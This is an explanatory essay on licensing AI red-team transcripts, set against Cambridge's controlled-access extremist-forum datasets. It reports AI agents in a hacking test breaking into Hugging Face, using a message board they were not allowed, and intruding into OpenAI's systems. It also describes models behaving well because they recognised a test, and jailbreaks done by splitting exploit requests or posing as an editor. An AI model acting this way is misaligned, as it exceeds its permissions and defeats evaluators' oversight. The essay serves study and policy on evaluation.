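# Licensing AI red-team transcripts: what controlled-access data on extremist forums shows

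## Why some harmful research data is licensed instead of published

Controlled access is a way of sharing research data that could do harm if anyone could download it. The body that holds the data (the custodian) vets researchers who request it, and those it accepts sign an agreement on how they may use it. Statistics offices and health services share records about individuals this way. For about a decade, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, a research group at the University of Cambridge, has shared millions of posts from extremist and criminal forums on similar terms.

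AI companies hold data that raises the same difficulty. Before they release a model, they have testers try to get harmful output from it, which the industry calls red teaming, and they publish the results mostly as scores and summaries. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released that September, reports how the model responded to harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. On the claude.ai website, 99.53% of the replies did not help with the harm, compared with 94.67% through the programming interface without the website's standing instructions. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house, and its own policy experts read the transcripts. OpenAI's briefer *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, from the same month, describes the model as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) than its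 predecessor, and covers the internal and external tests behind that claim in a few sentences.

An outsider who doubts either claim needs to see what the testers asked and what the model replied, which is the material a company has most reason to withhold. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that full transcripts would help outside evaluators verify reported results and catch faulty methods, but might also reveal details about specific pathogens or weak points in a model's safeguards.

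### What the records contain

A red-team transcript is the record of a tester's attempt to get harmful output from an AI model, with the prompts, the replies and any tool use, such as running code. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, list what OpenAI commonly had its outside testers write down: the prompts and replies, the category of the problem, a risk level (low, medium or high, for instance) and notes on how the tester settled on that level. Anyone checking the result later would also want to know who the tester was and which version of the model was on the other end. Here is an invented record, for a chatbot on a crossword website that must not give away the day's answers:

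| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | PuzzleBot 2.3, with the website's standing instructions |
| Tester | T-09, outside contractor, sets crosswords for a living |
| Category | Giving away answers |
| Prompt | Tester claims to be the puzzle's editor, says the answer file is lost, asks for 14 across |
| Reply | Model refuses to give the answer, then offers a hint: a curved yellow fruit, six letters |
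| Tool use | None |
| Score | 3, on a scale from 1 (no help) to 5 (full answer) |
| Tester's note | A refusal in form only. Anyone could fill in the squares from the hint. |

A grader who counts refusals would pass the model, while one who counts answers given away would fail it, so the percentage the company publishes depends on which grader it employs. Readers of the record can also learn to get answers by posing as the editor, which in this case only spoils a crossword.

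The same ambiguity arises in real evaluations. On drug-related requests, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit question and then give related practical details. In one case it declined to name an injection dose but then described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades conservatively, so it flagged many such replies even when they discouraged drug use. A reader with the transcripts could judge whether those replies were harmful or reduced harm, and might reach a better score than the published one.

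Reading the transcripts can also change the conclusion drawn from a whole round of testing. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, spent roughly 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for publicly known software flaws, and reported 11 candidate breaks. After reviewing the transcripts, Anthropic classed one of the 11 as vulnerability patching, which its policy permits. It concluded that in the other ten, the testers had split the job into small requests that its policy also allows. Four of those ten sessions ended in a working exploit, with a weaker model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic may well be right, but it was judging its own product, and readers of the system card cannot repeat the review.

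A misuse evaluation is a structured test of how far a model would help someone do harm, and its records contain the questions, answers and scores. Anthropic's harmful-request test is one kind, and another has people work with the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes from the biology exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which teams wrote reports with the model's help and graders marked them. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model. Such figures are used to estimate uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that someone gains from a model or a piece of information. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model fell short of the company's next biology threshold, but wanted to know what score would have crossed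 it.

Even a test score obtained honestly can prove very little. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much a run of tests with no harmful replies should change a reader's beliefs. Suppose the model gives harmful replies either at some rate *p* or at half that rate. If *n* independent prompts produce no harmful replies, the odds of the higher rate are multiplied by [(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ. With *n* = 520, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, and *p* at one in a hundred, this factor is about 0.07, so a reader who started at even odds should finish at about 14 to 1 in favour of the lower rate. With *p* at one in a thousand, the factor is 0.77, and the same reader should finish at 1.3 to 1. A test of that size with no harmful replies is therefore hardly any evidence against a rare and catastrophic harm.

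Transcripts do not fix this, because they add no new tests, but they do show how the testers worked. Kaur argues that a harm rate depends on the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling as well as the model, so a company can change the rate without changing the model. Attack procedures also differ greatly in how much evidence they provide. In Kaur's illustrative figures, one campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. A single failure of that campaign is as much evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 clean replies to a fixed list of prompts, where the harm rate in question is one in a thousand. If a campaign breaks safe and unsafe models equally often, its failure is no evidence of safety. Readers cannot distinguish between these procedures from a success rate alone.

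### Publish, withhold or license

A company sitting on a store of transcripts has three options.

Publishing red-team transcripts lets anyone check the scores and lets other researchers build on the prompts. The second benefit is substantial. When OpenAI tested its image generator DALL-E 3, Ahmad and colleagues report, the testers found gaps around misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI then had GPT-4 write more prompts like the testers' and used them to build automated tests that it could rerun with little effort. But publishing is less safe, and it can't be undone once others have copied the files. Ahmad and colleagues warn that exposing a jailbreak that is not yet widely known can speed up misuse.

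Withholding the transcripts is the safest way for a company to prevent leaks, but it gives up nearly all outside verification and reuse. Outsiders must rely on the company's summary, or sometimes only on its word. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI assured METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Even a summary can leave out what a careful reader needs. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) could not establish from the system card for Mythos 5.2 how often the model had recognised that it was being tested, although the card gives a figure of 43% for one set of transcripts. Those transcripts came from audits of the model's own conduct, not from misuse tests, but readers of misuse-test summaries have the same problem. Withholding probably also harms safety, because engineers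 at another company whose model has the same weakness cannot learn about it from the transcripts.

The custodian can also license the transcripts, which compromises a little on verification, reuse and security. A few approved people can check the scores, but everyone else has to trust them, and they may be unable to publish the reply that proves their point. Researchers can reuse the data only for purposes the custodian approves. Each additional reader could also lose or misuse the file.

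AI companies already vet outsiders for access to less guarded models. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. A company that can vet a laboratory for a less guarded model can presumably vet one for a set of transcripts. However, a company can cut off a customer's access to a model on its own servers, but not to a file on someone else's laptop.

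### How controlled access works

Any licensing scheme has a custodian, which holds the data and grants access. For red-team transcripts, the custodian could be the AI company or an independent body. The licensee is a named person the custodian allows to use the data. The two sign a data-sharing agreement, a contract that sets out who may use the data and for what purpose, how they must store it, and what counts as a breach.

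When some of the data is much more dangerous than the rest, the custodian sorts the data into tiers by how much harm a leak could do and sets access rules for each tier. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five tiers for biological data that people might use to train AI models. The vast majority of biological data would fall in the bottom tier, which would have no restrictions. The top tier would hold data that could teach a model how variants of a virus become more transmissible or more virulent than the known strains, and people would be screened before they could access it.

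Most custodians describe their controls with a checklist called the Five Safes. It originated at the UK's Office for National Statistics, where, according to the Bennett Institute's *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* (2023), its first use was to describe the office's Virtual Microdata Laboratory. *The Five Safes*, a page from the framework's own website, puts it as a set of questions, which in plain terms come to this:

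- **People.** Can the custodian trust the users? The University of Dundee requires training, approvals and a data user declaration before it lets anyone in, according to the University of Dundee's *The Five Safes Framework for TREs*.
- **Projects.** Is this a lawful, ethical and sensible use of the data? Under the version in the UK Data Service's *What is the Five Safes framework*, the data's owners approve each project for the public good.
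- **Data.** How much could the data itself disclose? A custodian might take out names and addresses before any researcher sees the file.
- **Settings.** Does the place where people work on the data prevent mistakes and unauthorised use? The UK Data Service has a Secure Lab for its sensitive datasets.
- **Outputs.** Do the results give anything away? Staff might hold back a table in which one row describes a single patient.

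A scheme's controls should be judged in combination. *Using the Five Safes*, from the same website, warns against taking the name to mean that a scheme must score well on every one. A custodian that puts a file on the open web cannot control who uses it or where, so it has to protect the data by anonymising the file completely. If researchers download a file under licence, the custodian can leave in more detail, but it still has to assume that some of them will be careless. In a trusted research environment, a locked computing system where researchers analyse data that they cannot take away, the other controls are strong enough that the data can stay highly detailed.

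### Three reasons to restrict data

Custodians restrict data for different reasons, and the reason determines which controls help. Some data identifies people. A leaked health record harms the patient it describes, and removing the name helps prevent that. Other data, including many posts on extremist forums, is illegal to hold or distressing to read. This data can harm the researcher, and Ahmad and colleagues count psychological harm to testers among the risks of red teaming. Some data also gives uplift, meaning that it could help a reader harm other people. A single transcript can raise all of these problems if it names the tester, contains abuse and records a jailbreak that still works.

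Most licensing regimes developed to protect people from being identified, or to control illegal and distressing content. The Five Safes framework reflects the first concern. The Bennett Institute words its question about data as how likely it is that someone could identify individuals in it, and the question about outputs in *The Five Safes* is whether the statistics are "non-disclosive". Neither question covers whether a competent stranger could build something with what they read.

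Bloomfield and colleagues come closest to a scheme designed for uplift. They adapt the Five Safes, drawing on work on securing private data, where controls on the data itself are more common than in AI safety. Their version asks how biologically hazardous the data is, and it checks outputs for dangerous sequences and usable laboratory protocols as well as private details. They have some early evidence that the data matters. The protein model ESM3 and the genome model Evo 2 both did worse on tasks about viruses when their developers left viral data out of the training set. But this evidence is about what a model learns from a dataset, and a red-team transcript can help a person who simply reads it. The scheme is also still a proposal, with tiers that Bloomfield and colleagues call preliminary. Established regimes have years of practice at checking outputs, but most of their checkers are skilled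 at spotting patients who could be identified from a table. Custodians would have to hire or train people to recognize a usable protocol in a page of text.

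## How Cambridge licenses its extremist-forum data, and the ten-year record

The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre opened in October 2015 to collect data on online crime and share it with other academics. Its founding director, Richard Clayton, had studied spam, phishing and similar abuse for two decades, often using data that companies supplied under non-disclosure agreements. In *Cambridge Cybercrime Centre*, the slides for a talk in San Diego, Clayton (2020) complained that nobody could reproduce the field's papers because their authors were not free to share the data.

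The Centre therefore collects most of its data itself, from public sources, and licenses it to academics. Its biggest forum collection is CrimeBB, which covers underground forums where people discuss hacking, trade stolen accounts and share ways of making money. Pankow, Hutchings and Clayton (2025) report in *A ten-year review of the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre* that it contains more than 129 million posts from 40 forums. ExtremeBB is the equivalent collection for extremist forums.

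### What ExtremeBB holds

A program called CrimeBot builds both collections. It visits each forum slowly, so as not to overload the server or get itself banned, and files new posts by author, thread and date. Vu, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *ExtremeBB*, a paper they later updated with data to April 2023, count 53,512,624 posts by 338,490 users on 12 forums. The user figure is the sum of the accounts on each forum, so someone with accounts on three forums counts three times. There are six categories, with two forums in each:

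| Category | What members do there | Posts (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| White supremacy | Promote race hatred and antisemitism | 12.4 |
| Inceldom | Blame women for their own lack of sexual relationships | 9.4 |
| Lookism | Discuss ways for men to look better, from workouts to surgery | 17.5 |
| Pickup artistry | Coach each other in getting women to have sex, sometimes by bullying or tricking them | 2.6 |
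| Men's movement | Argue that men should live apart from women | 1.0 |
| Online harassment | Organise trolling, stalking and the exposure of private details | 10.6 |

About a third of the posts come from the lookism forums, and much of the collection is fairly mild. Perspective, a Google tool that scores text for toxicity, rated a large proportion of posts as non-toxic, although it scored only the first 501 characters of each.

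By 2025 ExtremeBB had grown to 71.5 million posts on 17 forums. The Centre has also collected jihadi material since 2021. Wilson, Vu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Identifying and Collecting Public Domain Data for Tracking Cybercrime and Online Extremism* that the Centre needed outside experts to point it to the right Telegram and Discord channels, because jihadi communities are more scattered and shorter-lived than far-right ones.

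CrimeBot records the web addresses of images and videos but never downloads the files, because some could be illegal to possess. As a result, 5.96% of the posts in the 2023 version of ExtremeBB are empty, as are 11.34% of those on the larger of the two incel forums. Clayton told the reviewers in 2025 that the Centre does too little with pictures, since in some posts the picture is the whole message. Licensees could also still follow a stored address to an illegal image, so the safeguard protects them less than it protects the Centre.

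One reason to restrict a copy of these posts, most of which anyone can read on the forums themselves, is that someone could use it to work out who the users are. Pastrana, Thomas and colleagues (2018) raised this concern in *CrimeBB*. Identifying users is much easier with a database than with a web browser. Vu and colleagues matched rare usernames and posting patterns, and estimated that at least 2,346 users of Stormfront, the largest white supremacist forum in the collection, also had accounts on one of the pickup artist forums. Someone who wanted to expose users could go on matching accounts in the same database until they found one under a real name. Wilson and colleagues give the example of Netflix, which released film ratings without names, after which researchers identified some of the raters by comparing the ratings with public ones on the Internet Movie Database.

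### From application to download

An academic who wants ExtremeBB has to do the following:

1. Apply to the Centre with brief details of the project. According to Pete and Chua, in *An Assessment of the Usability of Cybercrime Datasets*, the Centre uses these to judge whether the data is relevant to the research.
2. Get the project through the ethics committee at their own institution. Cambridge's committee has approved the collection and sharing of the data, but Pete, Hughes and colleagues, in *POSTCOG*, stress that this doesn't give blanket permission for whatever licensees do with it.
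3. Have their institution sign the agreement with Cambridge.
4. Log in to the Centre's download site, copy the data and set it up on their own machine. It comes as snapshots (full copies as of a given date) for PostgreSQL, a free database program.
5. Download new snapshots as the Centre publishes them, with no need to apply again.

The ethics committee can be quick once it knows the data. A psychology professor told the reviewers that he already had approval for CrimeBB, so his new PhD students got the data on about their first day.

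Licensees can be students, and they can be based outside Britain. The 12 people interviewed for the review included a master's student and two undergraduates from outside Cambridge. Wilson and colleagues say the Centre has experience of sharing data in places including the United States, the European Union and China. The institution's signature probably matters a great deal for such licensees, because Cambridge knows little about an undergraduate abroad but can hold a university to a contract.

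Because updates are automatic, the Centre approves people for data that does not exist yet. Someone licensed when ExtremeBB covered 12 forums would presumably have received the other five without anyone reconsidering the application. The Centre does this because old data loses its value quickly. Many academics share a dataset only after publishing their own analysis, but Clayton told the reviewers that "in cybercrime, two-year-old data is not as much use". The Centre shares its data at once, and Clayton said "we haven't necessarily looked at it first ourselves". *WOMBIR Jan 2021*, a workshop position paper (Clayton, 2021), described the same policy four years earlier.

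It would be hard for the Centre to review every post before sharing the data. Reading all of ExtremeBB at one post every ten seconds, day and night, would take about 23 years. So the Centre collects only text from public forums and relies on the licence for the rest. This is reasonable if the worst post in the next snapshot is likely to be about as bad as the worst post in the last one. A custodian whose next batch might contain something far more dangerous would have to review it before releasing it.

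### What licensees agree to

Licensees may use the data only for research. In his slides, Clayton sets a narrower test, that the purpose "MUST be to tackle cybercrime", though he says the Centre might make exceptions for data it had collected itself. The test matters most for data that companies supply, because the Centre has to hold licensees to the purpose it promised the supplier.

Each project needs ethics approval and must comply with local law. Cambridge has licensees in 31 countries and would struggle to check either requirement itself, so it leaves the checks to institutions that know the local rules. The quality of the checks therefore varies by institution. Ethics approval has varied even within Cambridge. Pastrana and colleagues were exempt from it for collecting CrimeBB in 2018 and needed it only to analyse the posts, while Pete and colleagues later had approval for both collecting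 and sharing them.

Researchers who use the data must put their results in the public domain. Vu and colleagues say this is for transparency, and the rule also makes it harder to use the data for private intelligence work. But publishing results can expose people, because a reader can search for the text of a quoted post and find the account that posted it. Wilson and colleagues suggest keeping quotations short or avoiding them.

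Licensees also have to acknowledge the Centre in their papers, tell it about those papers, and tell it who is accessing the data. This lets the Centre find out what people did with the data and who has a copy.

Finally, a leak is a breach of contract, even if it happens through a model. Suppose a licensee trains a language model on ExtremeBB to study how incels argue, then puts the model online. Language models memorise some of their training text, so a stranger might get this one to repeat whole posts, usernames included. Vu and colleagues treat carelessly publishing such a model as a leak, just like exposing the database itself. This is a real possibility, since researchers have already trained hate-speech detectors on ExtremeBB and CrimeBB. Vu and colleagues do not give a penalty for a breach or explain how the Centre would discover one. They say the Centre encrypts its own copy of the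 data but describe no such rule for the licensee's copy.

The Centre provides all of this under one standard licence, with no tiers. The post *ExtremeBB* on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by Cambridge security researchers, tells applicants to expect "a standard license", and Clayton's slides describe the director as "not very flexible" about its terms. The Centre also distributes malware samples, and its slides offer no separate licence for them. Where data is too risky for the standard terms, the Centre either doesn't collect it, as with images, or doesn't share it. For example, it monitors traffic on the university's network for security, but the law does not let it pass the raw traffic to others.

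A single licence is much easier to run than a tiered one. Nobody has to classify posts or negotiate terms for each project, and one agreement can cover a whole research group. When Pete and colleagues wrote about CrimeBB, 48 agreements covered 168 scholars. But the Centre has never had to decide who should see the dangerous part of a collection and who should see only the rest, so its experience is not much help to a custodian that must.

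### How other archives share

Some other custodians of criminal and extremist material publish everything. Pastrana and colleagues describe the Darknet Market Archives, a public collection of pages from online drug markets and similar sites. It includes 1,908 copies of 35 marketplaces, totaling 3.2 terabytes. Another public dataset covers eight criminal forums, but its makers copied only parts of three and took the other five from leaked databases. Leaks can contain private messages and email addresses that forum visitors would never see, so an open archive can be more intrusive than a licensed one.

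Two schemes in Clayton's slides are more like Cambridge's. IMPACT let vetted researchers browse detailed descriptions of datasets, then negotiate terms with whoever held the one they wanted. Clayton compared IMPACT to eBay and the Cambridge Centre to Amazon. The APWG, which has shared the addresses of phishing sites since about 2004, was working on a formal code of conduct under European data protection law, with compulsory monitoring and auditing. In the slides, Clayton mentions no audits of the Cambridge Centre's licensees.

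Many jihadi collections stay private. Wilson and colleagues report that when the Centre approached experts who tracked jihadi groups online, many welcomed the idea and sent sources. Some preferred to keep collecting by hand, and others already had automated collections but could not share them for proprietary reasons.

Researchers seem willing to sign an agreement for data they can't easily get elsewhere. Pankow and colleagues, citing a 2025 study of data sharing in computer security, write that the Centre's datasets get significantly more use than most of the field's open ones. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because few open datasets are as large or as regularly updated.

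### PostCog, for people who could not open the files

Many licensees completed the paperwork but then could not use the data they had downloaded. In 2019 Pete and Chua invited 65 users to answer a survey, and 16 did. One found access fast and easy, but learned by trial and error that the database would load only in the version of PostgreSQL that the Centre used. Most respondents were technically skilled, so other users may well have had more trouble. Clayton recalled people coming back after a week to ask how to load the file.

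The Centre's response was PostCog, a website where licensees can search the forum collections without setting up a database. Pete and colleagues demonstrate it with an earlier study of "eWhoring", a fraud in which someone poses as a partner for online sex and sells the victim pictures of another person. For that study, researchers had to restore CrimeBB on their own machine, write database queries to find threads with "[TUT]" or "guide" in the title, and run a classifier to remove threads that only asked for a tutorial, which left 6,519 posts. In PostCog, a user picks the forum and board, types the two keywords, selects "tutorial" as the post type and downloads the results as a spreadsheet. Four people tested the first prototype and struggled with its filters, but all of them completed this task on the second.

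Classifiers assign PostCog's labels and sometimes make mistakes. One screenshot in the paper shows a post that released the source code for Mirai, a program that hijacks household devices and uses them to attack websites. The classifier labelled the poster's intent as aggressive, which Pete and colleagues say is wrong. Users can flag such errors.

Logging in to PostCog requires a signed agreement. Users can take their search results away, so the tool makes the data easier to use but doesn't confine it to the Centre's servers. By 2025, half of the respondents to the Centre's survey had used PostCog. However, all four outside postgraduates interviewed for the review had started out not knowing it existed, perhaps because they had heard about the data from supervisors who signed up before PostCog was available.

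### What the data has produced

Hannah Pankow carried out the ten-year review shortly before starting a PhD at the Centre, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *A decade of data sharing* (2025). Her co-authors are Clayton and Alice Hutchings, the current director. The review draws on 203 publications, a survey with 44 responses and interviews with 12 people, including the two directors and two researchers from inside the Centre. It is an insiders' account, and its summary calls the findings "overwhelmingly positive", but it reports complaints openly.

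To count the publications, Pankow and colleagues first tried to look up each licensee's papers, but too many licensees had changed institution, shared a name with someone else or kept incomplete profiles. They then relied mainly on the requirement that licensees mention the Centre, searching Google Scholar for its name and adding the Centre's own list. A few known papers cited only the article that introduced a dataset, so the reviewers added them by hand.

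The Centre's agreements now cover 473 scholars at 109 institutions in 31 countries, compared with about 100 researchers in February 2020. Of the 203 publications, 131 use the Centre's data, and 51 of those (39%) are by researchers with no affiliation to the Centre. Far more people request the data than publish with it:

| Dataset | Requests | Publications |
|---|---|---|
| CrimeBB | 314 | 65 |
| ExtremeBB | 86 | 12 |
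| CrimeCC (criminal chat channels) | 84 | 5 |
| Emails | 76 | 2 |

Some of the gap is harmless, because papers take years to appear, several people may work on one paper, and 36% of survey respondents had used the data for theses or student projects, which the search would often miss. But Pankow and colleagues also found signs that people request several datasets on speculation and then work with one. One student's supervisor had little idea what the data contained before the project began. Each unused copy adds to the risk of a leak without producing any research. The reviewers recommend a clear public description of each dataset, which would prevent some of these requests.

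The licence has also allowed outsiders to test the Centre's own conclusions. Britain's National Crime Agency ran online adverts warning that it was illegal to hire someone to knock a website offline. Researchers from the Centre found that attacks in the UK stopped growing, and credited the adverts. Asier Moneva and Rutger Leukfeldt later studied seven similar campaigns in six European countries, in work that Pankow and colleagues count among the research using the Centre's data. The results were mixed, and Moneva and Leukfeldt suggested that police visits to suspects might have contributed to the British result.

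The main complaints were about delays and set-up. Of those who rated the Centre's response time, 23.1% were dissatisfied, or at most nine of the survey's 44 respondents. One PhD student thought the Centre had forgotten the application and sent a reminder. The reviewers point out that some delays arise while the applicant's institution settles the legal terms, which the Centre cannot control. Technical difficulties setting up the data affected 32% of respondents. These numbers are small, and only about 12% of the people the survey reached completed it, so they are a rough guide at best.

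### Breaches and lost contacts

Pankow and colleagues do not report how many breaches or cases of misuse there were. Neither their 47-question survey nor their interview guide includes a question about whether a licensee has lost data, passed it on or seen someone else do so. The review is good evidence that a university can license this kind of data to hundreds of people and that they will do useful research with it, but it provides hardly any evidence of how often licensees break the rules.

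The Centre might never learn that a licensee had leaked ExtremeBB, because a leaked copy would look much like a copy that someone else had made of the same public forums. Even a clean record would therefore leave a lot of room for doubt. Let *p* be the chance that a given licensee leaks the data and *d* the chance that the Centre finds out about a leak. If licensees behave independently, the chance of no known leaks among 473 of them is (1 − *dp*)⁴⁷³. If the Centre discovers every leak, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.6%, or about three expected leaks in total. If it discovers one in ten, the chance falls to 5% only when *p* is about 6%, or about 30 expected leaks. For old posts from public forums, a few leaks might be tolerable.

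The review also gives no figure for applications that the Centre refused or that applicants abandoned, so nobody outside the Centre can tell whether its vetting turns away unsuitable people or mostly just delays them. The survey went only to people who had completed an agreement, which Pankow and colleagues acknowledge as a possible source of bias.

The Centre sent 452 survey invitations to people with a current or past agreement, and 74 of them, about one in six, bounced. Pankow and colleagues attribute this to students and junior researchers moving between institutions, which surely explains most of the bounces. The bounces are also the survey's one piece of evidence about oversight, because licensees are supposed to tell the Centre who is accessing the data. Either some of them didn't report a change or the Centre didn't update its records.

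The bounced emails mean that the Centre could not reach those licensees directly at the addresses it had used. That would matter if it found something in an old snapshot that no one should have and had to ask every licensee to delete it. This could happen, since the Centre sends out data that its staff may not have read. The bounces do not show that anyone misused the data or even kept it. Some of the agreements had ended, and some of those people may have deleted their copies when they left their institutions. Those institutions also signed the contract, and the Centre may have other contacts there.

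The Centre has little money to spare for the staff time needed to keep better track of licensees, who can hold their copies for longer than its grants last. Its current director told the reviewers that funding was its biggest challenge, and an internal researcher said that grants for long-term work were very hard to get. Clayton had made the same complaint in 2020, when the Centre's first five-year grant was about to end and its systems would have to rely on ad hoc grants and donated effort.

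## How outsiders get to see AI red-team transcripts now

Every academic who wants ExtremeBB signs the same licence. Outsiders who want to read an AI company's red-team transcripts usually have to negotiate, and what they get depends on the company, the model and how much the company trusts them. Few academics get access this way, but they can freely download some older transcripts from the first large collections, which were open to everyone.

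### The early open datasets

In 2022 Anthropic released 38,961 red-team transcripts alongside *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, a paper by Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues. Crowdworkers tried to get chatbots to say harmful things, then rated the success of each attempt from 0 to 4. Each entry includes the conversation, the rating, and the type and size of the model. The files are on GitHub under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change or sell them. Anthropic states in its notes that the data is meant for research on making models less harmful, but nobody has to sign anything to get it, and Anthropic can't know who has a copy.

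The next large collection came from DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, where 2,244 people attacked eight language models in August 2023. They worked in 50-minute sessions and sent the models over 165,000 messages. The organisers planned to give the data to researchers first and the public later. In 2024 Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that helped run the event, published a report on the results and put conversations from it online for anyone to download. A delay like this gives companies time to fix the weaknesses testers found. It would offer much less protection if a transcript contained a dangerous laboratory protocol, because the protocol would still work a year later.

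Both collections are useful for studying how people attack chatbots, but the models in them are at least three years old. Someone who doubts Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.1 needs transcripts from that model to check them.

### Three levels of disclosure

Charnock and colleagues draw on published evaluation reports, existing standards and the research literature to describe what a company could give an outside evaluator. The company can vary how much access the evaluator has to the model, how much the evaluator learns about it, and how long the work can take. The paper divides information into minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure, and lists red-team transcripts only under comprehensive disclosure.

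They then combine model access and information into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. They believe each level corresponds to a phrase in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that companies can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code says evaluators should have "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the company's own tests | Phrase in the Code |
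|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read replies | Assertions, such as a yes or no on whether internal results agree | "best practice" |
| AL2 | Also see some of the model's internal signals and train it further on the evaluator's own data | Methods, sample sizes and margins of error | "the state of the art" |
| AL3 | Full access to the model's internals | Full reports and red-team transcripts | "more innovative" processes |

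This is Charnock and colleagues' reading of the Code, and they expect the standards to change. If they are right, a company can currently follow best practice without showing an evaluator any transcripts of its own tests. They suggest AL3 for models that are a large jump in capability, or when a release decision depends on the evaluation.

They argue for sharing full transcripts mainly because a low score can have several explanations. The model may be unable to do the task, or the testers may not have pushed it hard enough. The model may have behaved well only because it recognised the test, a concern that the safety organisation Apollo Research raised about Claude Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates. A company may also have reported only the results with its safeguards on, which would make the model look safer than it would be after a jailbreak. An evaluator with the transcripts has a much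 better chance of telling these explanations apart.

Besides leaks, Charnock and colleagues worry that an evaluator who works for several companies could accidentally carry know-how from one to another. Companies also need staff to set up the safeguards, and those with the right experience may not have time. The paper's remedies include redacting details that don't affect the results, sharing the riskiest reports only with evaluators who have strong security, and using non-disclosure agreements.

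Charnock and colleagues conclude that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often invite outside assessments that no law requires. This is weak support for sharing transcripts, because those companies have mostly offered much shallower access. Their willingness to do so is little evidence of whether they would gain from handing over their records.

### Testers who make their own transcripts

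Outside evaluators often see none of a company's red-team transcripts. They get access to a model shortly before its release, run their own tests and keep their own records. The Code calls for most evaluations to last at least 20 business days, but according to Charnock and colleagues, the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week.

In June 2026, METR (2026) published a short evaluation of this kind for Claude Mythos 5. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and received a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, so the tasks were too easy to show the limit of its abilities. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information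 from Anthropic.

Testers may not be free to publish even the transcripts they make themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces extracts from the company's contracts with outside testers. Testers can use their work for research and academic publication, but they need OpenAI's written approval before they publish or disclose it. If a model is still unreleased on the proposed publication date, its outputs are confidential, as is anything the tester discovered by using it. Under one extract, confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets. A tester might then be able to share old transcripts, unless OpenAI argued that they contained a trade secret.

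OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but requiring its written approval gives it a veto, whatever its intentions. It has allowed METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular to publish reports. Outsiders cannot tell what those reports would have contained without the review.

AI companies sometimes show their test records to outside assessors. Before releasing gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download, OpenAI tested whether someone could retrain them to be dangerous in biology or hacking. Few outsiders have the infrastructure to repeat those experiments, so OpenAI spent several weeks sharing records of its test runs and details of its methods with outside assessors, who recommended changes. It adopted some and published its reasons for rejecting others. Researchers would use licensed transcripts similarly, to check a company's work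 without redoing it. But OpenAI chose the assessors in this case and decided what to do with their advice.

METR obtained deeper access in early 2026 for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before they act or reply. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

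### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually full account of how outsiders came to read a company's transcripts. The test, ExploitGym, asks agents to exploit software flaws, so the transcripts were records of a misuse evaluation, but the investigators wanted to use them to learn why the agents had attacked a real company.

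Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They received about 1,300 unredacted transcripts with raw chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on a message board they were not supposed to have. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated, and they had to ask OpenAI for any further data because they could not retrieve it from the company's systems themselves.

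OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine, June 26 to July 13. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had requested. The investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI also chose the transcripts. For the first two visits, it supplied about 285 that it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR noted the gaps, OpenAI searched for any agent that had used the main message board. It then shared 1,196 transcripts, some of which were in the first set. The larger set changed the investigators' understanding of events. They had thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a phase of a project, but learned on the third visit that it was the name of an agent.

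METR then checked whether the larger set was complete. It picked 100 messages at random from the message board, looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them, and used the results to estimate that agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. METR could do this only because it had the messages as well as the transcripts. A licensee who receives a company's selection of red-team transcripts would need a similar second record, such as a log of every test run, to find out what the company left out.

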